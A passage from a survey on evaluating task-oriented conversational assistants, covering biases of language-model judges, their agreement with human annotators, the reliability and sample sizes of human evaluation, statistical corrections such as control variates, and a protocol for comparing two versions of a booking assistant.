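The order in which a language-model judge sees two answers can change its verdict. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues measured this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They generated two answers to each question with the same model and had a judge compare them in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases, and in 30% it favoured whichever answer came first. Two answers from one model are often equally good, so the effect is probably smaller when one answer is clearly better.

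The usual remedy for order effects is to repeat the comparison with the order reversed. In *Mem-PAL*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested assistants that remember a user's preferences and had a judge compare each pair of conversations six times in different orders. They still reported BLEU for two simpler tasks, alongside GPT-4 scores.

Language-model judges also tend to prefer longer answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists, rephrased each list without adding information, and added the rephrased copy to the start of the answer. Two of the three judges each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in two. Reversing the order of the answers doesn't correct this bias, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) uses a statistical model to estimate which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been equally long. People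 may share the bias, since crowd workers preferred Facebook's longer chatbot replies, but a customer who wants a booking confirmed has little use for a longer message.

A language-model judge may also favour text from its own model family, which is a particular risk when the same model writes the test questions, answers them and scores the answers.

Leniency is harder to see, because high scores don't look wrong. In the warranty study, the judge gave 0.8 or more to 1,419 of 1,500 outputs (94.6%). People applying the same rubric gave 0.8 or more to 81.5% of the fine-tuned model's outputs in the 200-case evaluation. The two samples may differ in difficulty, so this is only a hint of leniency. Mo and colleagues then inspected the 81 outputs with low scores and found that many were acceptable. Inspecting only those outputs could not reveal scores that were too high. In the earlier trials, systems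 also usually looked better with simulated customers than with people.

### Voice calls scored by three annotators

A voice assistant that takes customers' calls can mishear them as well as misunderstand them. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, August 2026) compares two judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, with three trained annotators who used the same rubrics to score 242 conversations from an online shop and a telephone company. An annotator needed 24 to 36 minutes per conversation, or roughly 100 to 145 hours for the whole set, which explains the appeal of language-model judges.

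The table shows average scores on the telephone company's calls. The human column comes from one annotator, whom the researchers used as the baseline.

| Measure | Annotator | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of necessary confirmations that the assistant asked for | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.995 |
| Ideal number of turns divided by actual number | 0.875 | 0.963 | 0.985 |
| Share of irreversible actions that followed the customer's explicit consent | 0.993 | 0.199 | 0.186 |
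| Share of goals achieved despite a speech-recognition error | 0.051 | 0.270 | 0.317 |
| Turns needed to recover from an error | 1.67 | 0.42 | 0.93 |

The judges agreed well with the annotator on the first two measures. On the third, which is the closest to task success, they concluded far too often that the assistant had achieved the customer's goal after mishearing something. Their average count of turns per recovery was also below one, which is impossible if recovering takes at least one turn.

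The largest gap is on irreversible actions, such as cancelling a plan. According to the judges, the assistant had consent for only about one such action in five. The annotator found consent for almost all of them, and the other two annotators' averages were also about 0.8 or higher. Singh and colleagues conclude that people are stricter about safety and record more safety events. But by their own definition, a high score means that the assistant behaved safely, so the judges were harsher. This may be partly because the rubric is ambiguous about calls that the assistant hands to a human agent. Handing over a call about a locked SIM card is the right thing to do, but a judge can mark it as an unfinished task.

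The judges were too lenient on one measure and too harsh on another, so subtracting a constant from all their scores would not correct them. The researchers suggest correcting each measure separately, at least for the shop's calls, where the correlation between the judges' and the annotator's scores was 0.91 for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for GPT-5. But each correlation is based on only ten points, one per measure, and recovery turns are on a much larger scale than the rest. Without recovery turns, the correlations are about 0.70 and 0.76. The points are also averages, so the correlations don't measure whether a judge identified the particular calls that went badly.

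The human scores have problems too. On each of the twelve measures, one annotator's average for the shop is identical for all three versions of the assistant. Some annotators' averages for necessary confirmations are above 1, although the measure is a proportion. For one version, the three annotators' averages for recovery turns were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9.

### Audits by one person

*ATOD* (Zhang, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Amazon researchers, studies conversations in which a user pursues several goals at once, such as booking a salon appointment that depends on when a friend is free. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 write 1,000 such conversations and label each goal at every turn as open, pending, completed, failed or abandoned. One author then checked 2,880 decisions that a judge had made on 100 of the conversations.

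| Decision | Number checked | Author agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Did a goal's status change? | 1,850 | 94.2% |
| Does one goal depend on another? | 650 | 96.8% |
| Does the conversation support the assistant's unrequested suggestion? | 190 | 95.3% |
| Was that suggestion useful? | 190 | 81.6% |
| All | 2,880 | 94.0% |

Agreement was lowest on whether a suggestion was useful, which depends on the user. Some of that agreement is due to chance. If the judge and the author each found about 60% of the suggestions useful, they would agree 52% of the time by chance, and the kappa statistic used in PARADISE would be about 0.62.

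The author saw each decision and marked whether it was acceptable, which usually produces more agreement than scoring the conversations independently. Zhang and colleagues call the audit an initial check. They also tested whether the judge was biased towards its own model family by replacing it with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The scores of their goal-tracking program changed by 1 to 3.4 points.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, an IBM study, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) prompted three language models to rate customer-service test tasks like those in τ-bench. The models scored, for example, whether the expected behaviour followed the company's policy, and listed the rules that the customer's request would break. One author rated 50 tasks for comparison.

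The researchers report Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a correlation of 0.32 means the raters put 66% of pairs in the same order, and 0.67 means about 84%. The nine correlations, one for each judge on each of three measures, ranged from 0.32 to 0.67. They were highest, at 0.55 to 0.67, for the number of rules broken, where the judge is given the policy and only has to compare it with the request.

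Koren and colleagues' results also show how a rubric can mislead. The judges scored the airline tasks in τ³-Bench, which people wrote and then corrected, about as low as tasks generated by two small Llama models. The policy rubric deducts points for missing steps, but τ³-Bench usually states only the correct outcome, such as whether the airline should approve a cancellation. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that a short, correct answer loses points this way.

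In *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents*, Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) at Lowe's, an American home-improvement retailer, describe a system that scores about 50,000 chatbot records a day. They compared it with human labels on 12,980 records. This is by far the largest human sample among these studies, but each record has only one label, so the data can't show how often two people would have agreed. The system's average F-score across categories was 0.93 for sorting records by what the customer wanted and by product group. The system also scores helpfulness and truthfulness, but the paper gives no agreement figure for these, and a system that sorts questions accurately may still be unable to tell whether an answer is right.

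### Rubrics learned from ratings

A language-model judge may disagree with users because the developer chose the wrong criteria. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates that choice. A language model proposes rubrics for the task, a search adds existing metrics from a collection of 48, and a regression finds the weighted combination that best predicts a sample of human ratings. Using more than about 80 ratings brought little improvement.

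They tested it on five datasets. The table gives Kendall's correlation with the human signal, using Qwen3-32B as the judge.

| Task | What people provided | Plain judge | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | Ratings from 1 to 100 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Chat | Ratings of helpfulness | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | Thumbs up or down | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| Travel planning | Ratings of the resulting plan | 0.276 | 0.365 |
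| Code completion | Whether the programmer accepted the suggestion | 0.025 | 0.145 |

The learned combination was ahead on every task, but several of its leads were within the margin of error, and no correlation reached 0.4. The learned combination's correlation on travel planning was −0.03 when GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

Only the code completion data record what users did instead of what they said, and on those data the plain judge was hardly better than chance. Programmers may accept or reject suggestions for reasons that are not in the text, such as what they meant to write next. A customer may also decide whether to call back about a refund for reasons that are not in the transcript.

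Judges were much better at detecting degraded outputs. When Ryan and colleagues used a language model to make outputs worse, the learned metrics scored them lower in 81% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. This suggests that a judge can be useful in development for detecting when a new version is clearly worse, even if it can't rank two good versions as customers would. Ryan and colleagues also report that a metric developed with one model loses accuracy when another model runs it, so a team that changes its judge should refit the metric.

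### Tests for replacing annotators

A correlation of 0.5 or an agreement of 94% doesn't show whether a judge can replace a person, because people disagree too. Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed a direct comparison in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). At least three people rate the same sample of items, and 50 to 100 items may be enough. The tester leaves out one person and counts how often the judge is at least as close to the remaining people as that person is, and how often that person is at least as close to them as the judge is. The judge is allowed to do slightly worse because it is cheaper, and they suggest a margin of 0.2 when the annotators are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. The tester repeats this for each person, and the judge passes if it is significantly inside the margin for at least half of them.

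Suppose three people and a judge rate 100 booking conversations. The judge's rating is at least as close as the first person's to the other two people's ratings on 80 conversations, and the first person's is at least as close as the judge's on 85. Both counts include 65 ties. The judge is behind by 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.06. This gap is 2.5 standard errors below the expert margin of 0.2, so the judge can replace the first person if that person is an expert. It is less than one standard error below the crowd-worker margin of 0.1, so the result for a crowd worker is inconclusive. The same scores can justify replacing an expert but not a crowd worker because the margin is larger for people who cost more.

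The studies with one annotator can't use this test. Singh and colleagues could, because three people scored the same calls, but they would have to compare scores for single calls instead of averages. Passing would show that the judge rates like one more annotator, but not that the annotators are right. As with ratings of single replies, people who read only the transcript can't check the booking, so a judge that shares their mistakes will pass.

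### What a transcript leaves out

Judges agreed best with people when the rule was explicit and the evidence was in the text, such as when deciding whether one goal depends on another, whether a request breaks a written policy, or whether the assistant asked for a necessary confirmation. An explicit rule was not always enough, since the judges in the voice study had a definition of consent and still disagreed with all three annotators. A developer should therefore have people check each rule on a sample before relying on the judge for the rest. Stronger models will probably make fewer counting mistakes, but they will still need a rule for whether a handover counts as success.

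A language-model judge given the technician's notes can check whether a proposed repair matches them, but none of these studies tested whether a judge has the specialised knowledge to tell if the repair would fix the car. Testing this would require mechanics or a record of which cars came back.

The most serious gap for a booking system is the lack of a check that the booking was made. In an example conversation from ATOD, the assistant says that it has confirmed a salon appointment for 3:30 on 12 October, and the goal's label changes to completed. The salon and its appointment book don't exist, so the label depends entirely on the assistant's words. Zhang and colleagues say that they measure how well a program tracks goals in finished conversations, not live success. A developer can give the judge the log of tool calls so that it can check whether the assistant sent the booking and with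 what time. But a developer can also check the booking without a judge by comparing the database with the expected result, as τ-bench does.

A judge might still be useful where a database check is too slow or too expensive to run every time. Ryan and colleagues ran an airline assistant on 25 τ-bench tasks, eight times each, and fitted their metrics to the benchmark's pass or fail results instead of human ratings. They then improved the assistant's instructions automatically, using only the learned metrics to measure success. On 25 other tasks, its success rate rose from 60% to 72%, compared with 68% when they used the pass or fail results directly. The difference between 72% and 68% is well within the margin of error. So metrics that read only the conversation were about as useful as the database check for improving the assistant, once they had been fitted to 200 of its results.

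## How reliable human evaluation is and how many ratings it takes

Researchers validate BLEU, perplexity and language-model judges against human ratings, so careless or inconsistent ratings weaken those validations. Human evaluation is still the best way to find out whether a booking assistant works, but its many forms measure different things, and most published evaluations involve too few people to tell similar systems apart.

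### What each design can answer

"Human evaluation" can mean that a crowd worker rates one sentence for fluency or that a hungry customer tries to get a table.

| What people do | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Rate single replies in a transcript | Does the reply read well and fit the conversation? |
| Read two conversations and pick the better one | Which system do readers prefer? |
| Check a transcript against the booking record | Did the system do what the customer asked and follow the rules? |
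| Hold a conversation with an assigned goal | Can people get the task done with this system? |
| Use the system for their own needs | Do customers get what they came for, and do they come back? |

Reading a transcript takes less time than talking with the system, and several people can judge the same transcript, so researchers can measure how often they agree. But these readers judge a conversation that someone else steered. People who talk with the system themselves find out whether it understands their own way of asking, though each produces a different conversation.

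Ratings measure how good each system is, while a choice between two systems shows only which one readers prefer. If one assistant books the right table 10% of the time and another 15%, readers may well prefer the second, though neither is fit for use. Choices do let the reader see both texts at once. *TuringAdvice* (2020) uses them to measure usefulness. Crowd workers who have passed an exam compare a model's advice on a recent Reddit post with a person's advice and say which is more helpful. Three workers judge each pair, and the majority decides. If each worker were right 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be right 78% of the time.

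It also matters who does the judging. A crowd worker can tell whether a reply is clear, but only someone who knows the restaurant's or airline's rules can tell whether a refund was allowed, and only the customer knows whether the table booked was the one they wanted.

Researchers mostly use the cheaper designs. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) reviews the 165 papers with a human evaluation from the main conferences on text generation between 2000 and 2019. These papers contained 478 evaluations, each of a single quality. People scored texts one at a time in 207 evaluations and compared several texts in 72. Only 35 measured how well people performed a task, and 10 measured how users interacted with a system. In his history of the field, Reiter predicts that by 2036 researchers will mainly evaluate impact and safety and use qualitative methods.

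### Undefined criteria

Readers of those 165 papers often can't tell what the raters judged. The papers didn't define the quality being rated in 279 of the 478 evaluations, didn't give the question that raters answered in 311, and didn't name the quality in 98. They used 204 names for qualities, which Howcroft and colleagues reduced to 71 distinct qualities. "Fluency" alone had 15 meanings. Some papers used it to mean grammar, others readability or resemblance to human writing, and several a combination of these.

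Fifty questions asked about two or more qualities at once, such as how grammatical and readable a text is. A rater who finds a reply ungrammatical but clear has no right answer to give, and two such raters may choose different scores.

Nine of the paper's authors did the classifying and also struggled. Even in the final round, they needed 25 to 30 minutes per paper. They measured their consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for full agreement. In the last test, the five most consistent of them reached only 0.25 when classifying which quality a paper had evaluated. They blame this partly on missing information in the papers.

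Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020), in *Disentangling the properties of human evaluation methods*, conclude that nobody can generally say which evaluations are comparable, or which should give similar results on the same texts. Vague criteria also lower agreement between raters, as *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) points out, while well-specified ones cost more. For a booking system the extra cost is small. Raters have to guess what "Is the reply correct?" means, but there is little to guess in "Does the booking have the day, time and number of people that the customer asked for?"

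### Crowd workers and teachers

Even when the questions are clear, ratings depend on who gives them. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) ran the most common kind of crowd study on stories where they expected the human-written ones to score higher. They took 200 story openings, each with a short story by a Reddit user and one by GPT-2, a model that often wandered off topic. Three people rated each story from 1 to 5. The crowd workers came from English-speaking countries and had good records on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks.

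| Raters | Coherence: human, GPT-2 | Relevance: human, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers who saw one kind of story | 3.92 to 4.11, 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71, 3.44 |
| Crowd workers who saw both side by side | 3.83, 3.39 | 3.49, 2.70 |
| English teachers who saw one kind at a time | 4.38, 3.73 | 3.82, 2.54 |

Crowd workers who saw only GPT-2's stories rated them about as highly as other workers rated the human ones. When workers saw both kinds together, they rated the human stories higher. The three teachers rated the human stories higher even without seeing the two kinds together, perhaps because they rated 400 stories each and, by their own account, needed to rate 10 to 20 before their scale settled. Most crowd workers rated only one or two.

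The ranges in the first row come from repeating the same task on three weekdays with new workers. Ratings of how much people liked the same human-written stories went from 3.37 to 3.73, then to 3.42. A team that tested its old system on one day and its new one on another could mistake a difference like that for progress.

Many workers also rushed. On average, 42% of the ratings came from people who typically spent less than 40 seconds reading a story of up to 150 words and answering four questions. The platform's timer overstated working times because workers open several tasks at once. It recorded an average of 360 seconds for one worker who actually took 22.

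Crowd workers were only modestly cheaper than teachers. Rating 200 stories cost $144 with crowd workers, $187.50 with the teachers, and $262.50 with three certified teachers hired on a freelance site, whose results were similar to those of the first three teachers. Crowd workers may do better on short booking replies, which are easier to judge than stories, but they have the same reason to hurry.

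### Raters who look at the surface

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 crowd workers to decide whether a person or a model had written each of five texts. Guessing would give 50%. Workers were right 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was the larger GPT-3. With GPT-3, workers hardly agreed with each other (alpha between 0 and 0.05), yet they chose "definitely" for about half of the texts.

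The workers' explanations are more useful to a dialogue developer than their scores. In a sample of 150 responses about GPT-3, 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling and style, and 25% concerned content. Some workers took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author and others as a sign of a machine. Evaluators who focus on form could easily miss a booking assistant's mistake if it confirmed the wrong time in a well-written sentence.

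Clark and colleagues tried three short kinds of training on another 1,170 workers. Showing them three examples with the right answers worked best, raising accuracy to 55% and doubling the share of their reasons that were about content. The paper concludes that researchers should stop asking whether text seems human and test whether it helps someone do something. Models have become much more fluent since 2021, which strengthens the argument.

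Some crowd workers now use language models. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues had workers on Mechanical Turk summarise research abstracts, and estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of them had used one. The share may be lower among raters, since clicking on a scale takes far less effort than writing a summary, but a click leaves no text to check. The problem is worst in studies that validate a language-model judge, because if the raters ask a chatbot, the judge will seem to agree with people when it is agreeing with another model.

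### What agreement figures mean

Researchers usually report agreement as evidence that their ratings are reliable, but the figure is easy to misread. Suppose two people check whether 100 bookings succeeded. Both say yes to 90 and no to 2, and they split on the other 8, with each saying yes to four. They agree on 92%, but each says yes 94% of the time, so they would agree on about 89% by chance, and kappa is only 0.29. If the same two people check 100 bookings from a weaker system, both say yes to 50 and no to 42, and again split evenly on 8, they still agree on 92%, but kappa is 0.84.

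A low kappa or alpha can mean that the raters rated poorly or that nearly all the texts were equally good. The teachers who rated stories for Karpinska and colleagues had alphas between 0.14 and 0.25 for the grammar, coherence and relevance of the human-written stories, which were mostly fine. Their alpha was 0.54 for the relevance of GPT-2's stories, many of which had drifted off topic.

Raters sometimes apply different rules. In the study of voice assistants by Singh and colleagues, three trained annotators scored the same shop calls with one version of the assistant. They put the share of goals it achieved despite a speech-recognition error at 20%, 65% and 26%. They were much closer on the accuracy of critical fields, at 43%, 41% and 53%. If the first annotator had scored one version of the assistant and the second another, a 45-point difference on the first measure could have come from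 the annotators alone, so each rater should score every system.

Discussion helps resolve such disagreements, but it is practical only with a small, stable group. Two of the teachers in Karpinska and colleagues' study met to discuss the 60 stories on which their ratings differed most. For about 20% of these stories, one of them no longer agreed with their own earlier rating, which they attributed to lapses of attention. They reached a consensus on 80% of the stories they still disputed.

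### Repeating an evaluation

A more direct test of reliability is to run the whole evaluation again. *ReproGen* (Belz, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) proposed a shared task in which research teams would repeat each other's human evaluations. ReproHum, a later project also led by Anya Belz, set out to do this systematically. In 2023 the project reported that only 13% of the papers it considered had few enough obstacles and enough obtainable information to be repeated. All but one of the experiments it selected had flaws that made repeating them questionable. The team changed its plan to standardise each experiment first and then run it twice.

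In the crowd study, the same task gave different results on different days, whereas here researchers mostly couldn't get as far as comparing results. A published human rating may be sound, but readers usually can't check it.

### How many conversations a comparison needs

Small samples are the easiest of these problems to fix, because a developer can calculate the right size in advance. The best system in Takanobu and colleagues' trial with people succeeded in 62 of 100 conversations. Suppose its developer believes that a new version succeeds 70% of the time and wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. (That chance is called the power of the test.) If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, each version needs about

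n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

conversations. Here that is 7.84 × 0.4456 / 0.0064, or about 550. The requirement grows with the square of the precision, so telling 62% from 66% takes about 2,260 conversations with each version.

With 100 conversations each, the developer would detect the real 8-point improvement only about 22% of the time. At that size, only a gap of about 13 points or more counts as significant, so any significant result would exaggerate the improvement.

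Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found that such undersized studies are common. They reviewed 41 papers from a large 2019 conference that used human ratings to compare systems. In 69% of the experiments people rated 100 texts or fewer, and in 57% three people rated each text. If ratings vary as much as they typically did in the larger datasets the paper analysed, 100 texts and three raters are too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5). Studies that ask people to choose between two systems can also be too small. If 65% of people really prefer system B, a study with 100 people has a better than 80% chance of showing it, and a study with 25 people has about a 30% chance.

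Giving both systems the same tasks can greatly reduce the number of tasks needed. Suppose that only the old version succeeds on 6% of tasks, only the new one succeeds on 14%, and they do equally well on the rest. The developer then needs about 245 tasks, with one conversation per version on each, instead of 550. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) found that using different inputs for the two systems raised the variance of the comparison in six sets of translation ratings by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset. In a trial with people, different participants should do the two versions of a task, since someone who has just booked a table knows what to expect the second time. This removes some of the benefit, because people vary as well as tasks.

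Collecting several ratings from each participant reduces the effective sample size. If 110 people each hold five conversations with a system, and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 550 conversations give about as much information as 390 independent ones (550 / (1 + 4 × 0.1)).

A team collecting ratings of transcripts must also decide whether to get more ratings of each text or cover more texts. Card and colleagues recommend more workers per text, which helps when the number of texts is fixed, but a team with a fixed budget usually does better to rate more texts. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) reports that when crowd workers rated the overall quality of summaries, differences between raters contributed as much variance as differences between summaries, 0.28 each. If 300 people each rate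 a different summary, the variance of the average is (0.28 + 0.28) / 300. If they rate 100 summaries three times each, it is (0.28 + 0.28/3) / 100, which is twice as large. Some texts still need multiple ratings so that the team can measure agreement.

### Using automatic scores to stretch human ratings

Even an unreliable automatic score can reduce the number of human ratings a team needs, if people correct it. Suppose a restaurant chain has logs of 2,000 conversations and wants to know how often its assistant made the booking the customer asked for. A language-model judge reads them all and passes 76%. Staff then check a random 200 against the booking records.

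| | Staff: right booking | Staff: wrong booking |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 124 | 36 |
| Judge: fail | 8 | 32 |

The staff found the right booking in 132 of the 200, or 66%, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.6 points either way. But the judge passed 80% of these 200 and only 76% of all the conversations, so the sample was probably a slightly lucky one. The control-variate estimate, which Chaganty and colleagues brought to text evaluation from simulation statistics, adjusts for this:

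estimate = average rating − λ × (average score on the rated items − average score on all items)

The weight λ is the covariance of scores and ratings divided by the variance of the scores. For a pass-or-fail judge, it is the success rate among the conversations the judge passed minus the rate among those it failed, which here is 124/160 − 8/40 = 0.575. The estimate is 66 − 0.575 × (80 − 76) = 63.7%, and its interval shrinks to 5.8 points either way. Without the judge, the staff would have had to check about 254 conversations to get the same precision. The judge alone would have given 76%, which is about 12 points too high, despite an interval of under 2 points.

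When there are many more unrated items than rated ones, the variance is multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the score and a single person's rating. The fraction of ratings saved is therefore r². A correlation of 0.35 saves about 12% of the ratings, and 0.7 saves about half. BLEU-4's Pearson correlation of 0.14 on the Twitter replies described earlier would save 2%. A negative correlation saves as many ratings as a positive one of the same size, because λ can be negative.

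Chaganty and colleagues tested the method on about 10,000 judgments of summaries and answers to questions, using BLEU and three similar metrics. It reduced the number of ratings needed by only 7% to 13%. Their analysis shows that better metrics alone would not fix this, because the saving also depends on how much raters disagree. The saving is ρ² / (1 + γ), where ρ is the metric's correlation with the average opinion of many raters and γ is the variance between raters divided by the variance between texts. For the overall quality of summaries, γ was 1, so even a perfect metric would save only half the ratings. When workers instead corrected each summary and the researchers counted the corrections, γ fell to 0.36, so a perfect metric could save almost three quarters of the ratings, although counting corrections measures something slightly different from quality.

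In 2023, statisticians developed a closely related method called prediction-powered inference. It compares the average score on the rated items with the average on the unrated ones and chooses λ accordingly. With the best λ, the two formulas give the same answer. Gao and colleagues extended the method to differences between two systems. The savings then depend on whether the metric's difference on an input matches the raters' difference. On English-to-German translations from 2022, BLEU saved 1.3% of the ratings, and the best metric, a large network trained on human ratings, saved 15.5%. Both metrics correlated much more strongly with human scores when averaged over whole systems, at 0.69 and 0.94, so a metric can rank systems well and still save few ratings.

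Gao and colleagues also tried a method that prompts a language model to score translations. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. After correction with human ratings, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from the human ratings alone.

Other recent work applies the method to language-model judges in other settings. Pierre Boyeau and colleagues reported in 2025 that adding GPT-4's judgments to a set of human labels could increase the set's effective size by up to 50%. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses the method to evaluate rankings. However, Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved in 2025 that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce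 the number of human labels needed by more than half. This limit affects developers of the strongest assistants, who almost by definition have no more accurate model to use as a judge.

The correction requires a random sample of rated items, so a team that checks only the conversations its judge marked as failures, as the warranty researchers did, can't use it. Very small samples are risky too, because the team has to estimate λ from the same few ratings. In Gao and colleagues' simulations with 20 ratings, a standard test that should have raised false alarms 5% of the time did so up to 12% of the time. A permutation test, which repeatedly swaps the two systems' results at random to see how large a gap arises by chance, stayed near 5%.

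### A protocol for comparing two versions of a booking assistant

These steps put the findings together for a developer who has an old and a new version and can pay participants.

1. Collect goals from real requests, including some that the restaurant can't meet, and write down the correct outcome of each. Decide how small an improvement would still matter, calculate the number of conversations, and fix the analysis before anyone takes part, as Card and colleagues advise.
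2. Try the whole procedure on a few people first. *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (2021) reports that none of the papers it surveyed had done so, although it is normal practice in fields with a longer tradition of questionnaires.
3. Recruit participants who resemble the customers in age, dialect and experience. Assign them to the two versions at random, run both on the same days with the same goals, and limit how many conversations one person can hold.
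4. Take task success from the booking record. Then ask the participants concrete questions with one quality in each, such as whether they had to repeat anything. A short scale may be enough, since Chaganty and colleagues found more disagreement between raters with five levels than with three.
5. Have at least two trained people read a random sample of the conversations together with the booking records, without knowing which version produced them. Ask them to mark the turn that justifies each verdict. In Chaganty and colleagues' question-answering task, asking for evidence in this way improved the judgments at no extra cost. Send disagreements to a more senior reader, as Singh and colleagues did.
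6. Report the percentage of agreement, an alpha or kappa, and the share of successes in the sample, because the second figure means little without the third.
7. If a judge has scored the remaining conversations, publish the corrected estimate with its interval, next to the estimate from people alone.
8. Publish the exact instructions and questions, the definition of each quality, the number, pay and selection of the raters, and the anonymised ratings. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) is a form for recording most of this, largely as multiple-choice questions, so that other researchers can compare two experiments or repeat one.
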